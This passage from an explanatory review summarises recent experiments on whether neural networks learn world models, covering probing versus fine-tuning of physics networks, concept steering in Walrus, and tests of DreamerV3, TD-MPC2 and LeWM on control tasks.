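Several newer experiments look for mechanisms in other networks, though all of them use specialised networks rather than leading language models.

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that Vafa and colleagues damaged the network's knowledge of physics by fine-tuning it. Internò's team repeated the orbit experiment with the network's weights frozen and trained only a linear probe. The probe recovered the inverse-square pattern of gravity in unfamiliar systems with a correlation above 0.90, while methods that fine-tuned the network could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. During fine-tuning, the network's deeper layers stopped tracking speed and distance, which change along an orbit, and relied on constants such as mass.

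Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that simulate gases. The networks had failed to learn one simulation, of a supernova, properly, but fine-tuning still produced accurate estimates of the gas's energy, presumably because the network learned the answer during the test. Their frozen probes avoid this problem but show only what a network contains. Vafa and colleagues' result is still a concern for anyone who plans to fine-tune a network for a new task.

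In *Physics Steering* (2025), researchers added directions representing physical concepts to the internal state of Walrus, a large network trained on many kinds of physical simulation. This changed the simulations Walrus produced, which is evidence that it uses such concepts, but not that it has learned the laws that connect them.

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, three systems designed to learn a predictive model of their environment, on simple tasks such as swinging a pendulum or balancing a pole on a cart. The test, which resembles the one for causal abstraction, is whether the internal state that a system predicts after an action matches the one it computes from what actually happens.

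None of the systems solved its task by modelling the environment faithfully. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards even though their internal predictions soon went wrong. When the systems learned from images, their predictions for the cart and pole diverged from the real path within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. One weak point was velocity, which a single image doesn't show. The comparison may be somewhat harsh because Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used random actions to reach a wide range of states, and an agent trained to keep a pole upright may have seen few of them.

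These results are compatible with the theorems. The theorem about general agents applies only to agents that can pursue many long-term goals, which it proves must have a world model, whereas DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned each task separately. LeWM learns to predict without being given a task and then plans with its predictions, so it can't succeed without a reasonably accurate model. Its predictions weren't good enough, and it did poorly on the tasks.
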